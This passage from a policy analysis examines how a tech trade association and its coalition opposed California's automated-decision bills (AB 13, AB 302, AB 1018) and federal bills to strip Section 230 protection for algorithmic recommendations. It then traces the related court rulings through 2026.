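The third objection was that the bill would discourage companies from adopting software that reduces human bias. The original version required companies to compare their systems with alternatives, and the coalition feared that they would choose human judgement because it involved less paperwork. That could happen, since human decision-makers did not need an assessment. But the comparison would also have let a company show that its software was fairer than the people it replaced. Assembly staff acknowledged that well-designed systems may reduce human bias. The bill's effect on adoption would have depended on how much the assessments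 cost, which nobody had estimated.

### Waiting for the privacy agency

In November 2020, California's voters approved a new privacy agency and instructed it to write rules on automated decisions. The coalition argued in March that the legislature should not contradict the voters' choice. This argument was reasonable, because AB 13 regulated private companies at the time and might have conflicted with the agency's rules.

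The coalition dropped this argument in April and revived it in July, when it fit the bill less well. By then AB 13 concerned what state agencies bought, but as Senate staff noted, the provision the coalition quoted was about people's rights to get information about businesses' use of automated decisions and to opt out of it.

Waiting for the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions would also have taken a long time. California did not approve them until September 2025, and gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while AB 13 would also have covered software that supports a decision. They apply to businesses, so they would not have governed how a state agency chooses a benefits system.

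### What happened to the bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AB 13 (Greenlining Institute, *Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act Passes Key Committee*), but the bill went no further that year. The California Chamber of Commerce credited its coalitions' opposition for this. That may be right, although lobby groups have an interest in claiming influence, and AB 13 had won every recorded vote up to the July hearing. The legislature later replaced the bill's text with language on another subject (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023).

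AB 302, a separate bill that became law in 2023, kept the inventory. It requires the Department of Technology to list state agencies' high-risk systems and describe what each system decides, what data it uses and how agencies limit the risks. It doesn't require impact assessments from companies. The Assembly passed AB 302 by 79–0, and Senate staff knew of no opposition.

AB 302 also addressed much of the coalition's criticism of AB 13's definition. It covers only processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, whereas AB 13 gave these only as examples. It exempts calculators but does not list spreadsheets among the exemptions. It's hard to tell whether business groups accepted the bill because the definition was better or because it imposed no requirements on their members. The July 2021 letter suggests the second reason mattered, since the coalition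 did not use it to object to the inventory already in AB 13.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), introduced after the association had closed, keeps "simplified output" and the exemption for calculators from the definition the association opposed. The bill, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is broader and would also regulate private companies. If the association's members worried in 2021 that a definition written for state contracts would later apply to them, they had good reason. The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). It reached the Senate floor, but Senator Wiener had it moved to the inactive file that September, according to Plural Policy (2025). A narrower bill on state agencies' own systems stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) shows.

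## How did the association answer bills to make platforms liable for their recommendation algorithms?

In October 2021, three months after the coalition's last letter on AB 13, the association opposed two federal bills that would have let people sue large platforms over what their algorithms recommended. It argued that algorithms run ordinary online services and catch harmful content, and that the threat of lawsuits would disrupt both. These statements are in the association's name alone, so they are better evidence of its views than the coalition's California letters. But they are short and mostly concern algorithms in general, and several of the arguments apply poorly to the bills.

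### Lawsuits after harm, or study beforehand

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. If someone uploads a defamatory video to YouTube, the victim can sue the uploader but usually not YouTube. Techdirt's *Another Section 230 Reform Bill* explains that the law also leaves services free to run their sites as they see fit. MediaPost's *Senate Bill Threatens Web Companies With Lawsuits Over Recommendations* notes that the First Amendment separately protects a company's right to publish lawful speech, however offensive.

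Suppose a video app recommends a dangerous dare to a child, who copies it and is badly hurt. A law like the Algorithmic Accountability Act might have made the company study its recommendation system in advance, whether or not the system had hurt anyone. The regulator could have acted against the company for skipping the study, but the family would have received nothing. A bill that removes Section 230 protection only takes away one of the company's defences when the family sues. It doesn't require a study, and the family must still show that the company broke some other law and that this caused the injury.

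The two approaches can conflict. Fear of damages gives the company a reason to test its system but, as with AB 13's assessments, also a reason not to put bad results in writing.

### The 2021 bills

Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021) with three colleagues on 15 October. Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo had first proposed the other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021), in 2020 and reintroduced it in March 2021. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced an almost identical text, the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021), on 20 October.

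| | Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act | Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations covered | Those that use information about the individual user to make a post more prominent | Any ranking or similar change in how posts appear, personalised or not |
| Harms covered | Physical or severe emotional injury to anyone, if the recommendation materially contributed to it | Conspiracies against civil rights, failure to prevent them, and international terrorism |
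| Exempt ways of choosing posts | Answers to a user's own search | Answers to a user's own search, and sorting that users can easily understand, such as by date, rating or views |
| Exempt companies | Services with 5 million or fewer monthly users | Services with 10 million or fewer monthly users |

Both bills also exempted infrastructure such as web hosting and cybersecurity. A service would have been exempt if it stayed under the user limit in at least three of the previous 12 months, so a large seasonal site could have qualified.

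Pallone's bill applied if a company "knew or should have known" that it was making a personalised recommendation of the material, or made one recklessly. Any company with a personalised feed knows that it makes such recommendations, and that could have been enough to meet the test, though the company might have argued that it had to know it was recommending the particular video. Under either reading, despite the word "malicious" in the bill's title, the victim would not have had to show that the company knew the video was harmful.

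Senator Ed Markey and Representative Doris Matsui introduced a third proposal, the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, on 27 May 2021. It would have banned online platforms from using algorithms that discriminate against protected groups and required them to keep documentation for the FTC to review, according to EPIC's *Senator Markey, Rep. Matsui Introduce Bill to Increase Transparency and Decrease Discrimination* (2021). Kagan (2021), in *What is the 'Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act?'*, adds that platforms would have had to explain what personal information they collected and how their algorithms weighed it when promoting or withholding content.

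Senator Ed Markey's bill was the only one of the three that plainly dealt with a platform showing advertisements for well-paid jobs mostly to men. A woman who never sees such an advertisement has not suffered a physical injury, and probably not a severe emotional one. Fight for the Future's *Sen. Ed Markey (D-MA)'s new bill on data harvesting and algorithmic discrimination* (2021) praised Markey for leaving Section 230 alone. The association made no known statement on the bill. A statement would be useful because the bill addressed bias, which the association had said concerned it, but also mandated the kind of disclosure it had resisted in California.

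### What the association said, in order

In July 2021, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Luján proposed removing Section 230 protection when platforms' algorithms promote health misinformation during a public health emergency, according to Axios' *Klobuchar bill takes aim at health misinformation on social media* (2021). The association's index of its *Statements* lists a response on 22 July, but the title alone doesn't show what position the association took.

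The Internet Association's president, K. Dane Snowden, answered Pallone on 14 October, the day the sponsors announced their bill. In the association's *Statement On Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act*, he argued that algorithms enable everyday services and help companies deal with harmful content, and that "no single algorithm" decides what people see. He called the bill's definitions "overly broad and unworkable" and said the association wanted to work with the committee's leaders.

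Six days later Snowden responded to Luján's bill. He said people post billions of items a day, and algorithms are the fastest way to keep up with bad actors. He repeated, almost word for word, a warning from his first statement that liability "may unintentionally disrupt" the systems that protect users. The two bills were very different, so the repetition suggests that the association objected more to liability for algorithms in general than to the details of either bill.

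On 1 December a House subcommittee held a hearing on several proposals to change Section 230, including both bills. Snowden said afterwards, in the *IA Statement on Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, that the proposals could give bad actors a "roadmap" for hiding dangerous content, increase litigation and hinder innovation. After a Senate hearing on 9 December, he said in the *IA Statement on Communications, Media and Broadband Subcommittee Hearing* that "one-size-fits-all" policies on how companies offer users choice and control would not work. The association announced its closure on 15 December, and by 17 December it had published another statement, on a House consumer protection hearing.

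### Which arguments fit the bills

Snowden's everyday examples were email, shopping, messaging, streaming and playlists. Pallone's definition of an algorithm covered almost any program that ranks or orders information, but a company would have lost its Section 230 protection only over a serious injury, which a playlist is unlikely to cause. Shopping is a better example. If Amazon used a customer's past purchases to recommend an outside seller's phone charger, and the charger burned her, Amazon might have been unable to use Section 230 against a claim over the recommendation. The examples have little bearing on Luján's bill, which covered only a short list of civil rights and terrorism claims.

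The argument about harmful content is more serious, because no company could check billions of posts by hand. Neither bill would have made companies liable simply for removing a post, since both changed the paragraph of Section 230 that covers publishing other people's material and left alone the paragraph that protects removal in good faith. But a flaw in Luján's bill supports the association's warning. The bill applied whenever an algorithm ranked a relevant post, even if it moved the post down. A platform that pushed a terrorist recruitment video to the bottom of every feed would therefore have lost Section 230 protection, although it would presumably have had a better defence at trial than a platform that put the video at the top. Pallone's bill largely avoided this problem by covering only increases in prominence.

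NetChoice, another trade group for internet companies, predicted that the Malinowski and Eshoo bill would have almost the opposite effect. It expected sites to take down too much to keep their legal protection, possibly including legitimate posts by groups like Black Lives Matter. That seems more likely than the association's prediction, since a company that can be sued for promoting a post has a stronger reason to filter. The company could also leave doubtful posts up but stop recommending them, which would harm free speech less than removing them.

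No single algorithm decides what a user sees. One program may pick 500 candidate videos, another predict which ones the user will watch, and a third remove those that break the rules. Although this could make it hard to prove which program was responsible, Pallone's bill didn't require a plaintiff to identify a single cause. It was enough that a personalised algorithm had made the video materially more prominent and that the recommendation had materially contributed to an injury. Snowden's point works better as a reason to fear that lawsuits over recommendations would also involve the moderation software that runs alongside them.

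His complaint about definitions was probably his best argument against Pallone's bill, as it had been for the coalition against AB 13, but he didn't say which definitions he meant. The bill defined a "personalized algorithm" as one that "relies on information specific to an individual". A feed that shows the newest posts from accounts a user follows fits that definition, because it relies on the user's list of accounts. Pallone's bill, unlike Luján's, didn't exempt sorting by date, so a platform couldn't be sure that switching to such a feed would restore its protection. Pallone's bill also left "severe emotional injury" undefined. The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in his testimony for the 1 December hearing that defamation often causes such injury, so YouTube could have become liable for recommending a video that turned out to be defamatory (Volokh (2021)). That would extend liability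 well beyond the extremism that the sponsors emphasised.

The "roadmap" argument would make most sense against a bill like Markey's, because people who know how a filter works can try to evade it. The two liability bills did not require companies to publish anything about their algorithms. Lawsuits might reveal some details, though judges can keep trade secrets out of public view. Luján's exemption for easily understood sorting raises a related problem, because anyone can try to manipulate a list sorted by views by generating fake views. Snowden was right that the bills would lead to more litigation, though they were intended to do so.

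His objection to uniform rules also suits a different kind of bill, one that prescribes the controls a platform must offer its users. The liability bills let companies decide how to avoid causing harm. Those bills did apply one standard to video sites, shops and social networks, but most injury law also applies one standard to different kinds of business.

### The sponsors' evidence

Pallone argued that companies should answer for their conscious decision to design algorithms that promote extremism and disinformation. "The time for self-regulation is over," he told The Washington Times (2021). Supporters included Rashad Robinson of the civil rights group Color of Change, who said in a statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee that companies knowingly programmed their platforms to spread misinformation and racial intimidation for profit.

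Luján chaired the Senate hearing. According to its record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), he said that companies design algorithms to predict which content will provoke a response and then amplify it to increase their growth and revenue. His main evidence came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents that autumn. Luján said she showed that Facebook had internal warnings that its amplification was making political conversation more extreme, and that its algorithms favoured anger and outrage because of decisions by senior leaders.

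This is better evidence than anything in the association's statements, which contain no data on how much harmful content its members' algorithms removed or promoted. It undermines the suggestion that algorithms are mainly a safeguard. But it concerns Facebook's effects on public debate as a whole, while a court has to decide whether a recommendation caused a particular injury. Some of the supporters' evidence was less relevant. Senator Luján's office's *Luján Introduces Legislation to Hold Tech Platforms Accountable for Algorithmic Promotion* cites a survey in which 22% of American Jews said they had been the target of an antisemitic remark online in the past five years. The survey shows how common the abuse was, but not whether algorithms had spread it.

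In the *IA Statement on Consumer Protection and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing*, Snowden said the association supported "targeted approaches" such as a national privacy framework. Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, had also recommended a federal privacy law to the Senate hearing. She put it first because she blamed much of the harm on a business model that collects personal data to target advertising and hold people's attention, but she also wanted laws on transparency and accountability for online harms. A privacy law could limit the data behind personalised recommendations, but it wouldn't necessarily compensate anyone whom a recommendation had hurt. The association had wanted such a law since at least 2018, so its support in December 2021 was not much of a concession.

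### Where the law stands in late 2026

Congress passed none of the three bills. Pallone's lapsed in January 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021 (H.R. 5596)*. LegiScan's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) lists the Malinowski and Eshoo bill as dead in committee. Markey and Matsui reintroduced theirs after it "failed to gain traction", according to Next TV's *Bill Banning Algorithmic Discrimination Reintroduced*. A newer Senate proposal, listed by AGORA as the *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), would also limit Section 230 for some social media companies, but had not become law by February 2026. It is separate from the similarly named assessment bill.

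Courts have meanwhile begun to do some of what the bills' sponsors wanted, though not all courts agree. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 protected Google's recommendations of Islamic State videos. In 2024 it ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about which posts to display and how, but it did not address Section 230. Later that year, a federal appeals court applied *Moody* to Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's algorithm had shown a child a video of the "Blackout Challenge", as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes. The court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, they are also its own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech.

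Calvert (2026) argues in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that this confuses two areas of law, because arranging other people's posts doesn't turn each post into the platform's own speech. His distinction is persuasive when the claim is about what a video says, but less so when the complaint is that the platform chose to send it to a child. In April 2026, two judges on another federal appeals court also argued for a narrower reading of Section 230 in *Doe v. Meta*, though only in concurring opinions.

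The most recent major ruling came from New York's highest court on 23 November 2026. Survivors and relatives of people killed in a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket had sued several platforms, alleging that their products helped radicalise the gunman. A lower court had held that Section 230 protected the recommendations (Cahill, *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social*, 2025). The top court upheld the dismissal 4–3 (Peltz, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026), but mostly for a different reason. It relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, and found that the attack was not a foreseeable result of how Meta, Alphabet and Reddit had designed their platforms (Goldman, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, 2026).

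Pallone's bill would therefore probably not have saved the claims against those three companies, since it removed a defence without changing the ordinary rules on causation. The ruling also weakens the association's case against the bill, because it shows that courts can reject claims against platforms without Section 230. But companies would still have had to pay for the litigation, and three judges would have let this case continue.

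The New York court left open claims by people who say a platform's addictive design harmed them directly, and plaintiffs elsewhere have had more success with these claims. Two verdicts in March 2026, in Los Angeles and New Mexico, appeared to show that plaintiffs can get around Section 230 by suing over design, including recommendation algorithms (Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*). Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Massachusetts' highest court has also ruled that Section 230 does not block claims over Instagram's allegedly addictive features (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, 2026).

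In August 2026 a federal appeals court said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from lawsuits (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). That month Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue claims about addictive design (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026). Even if the justices take the case, they could decide it without settling whether a platform is liable for recommending a particular harmful post.
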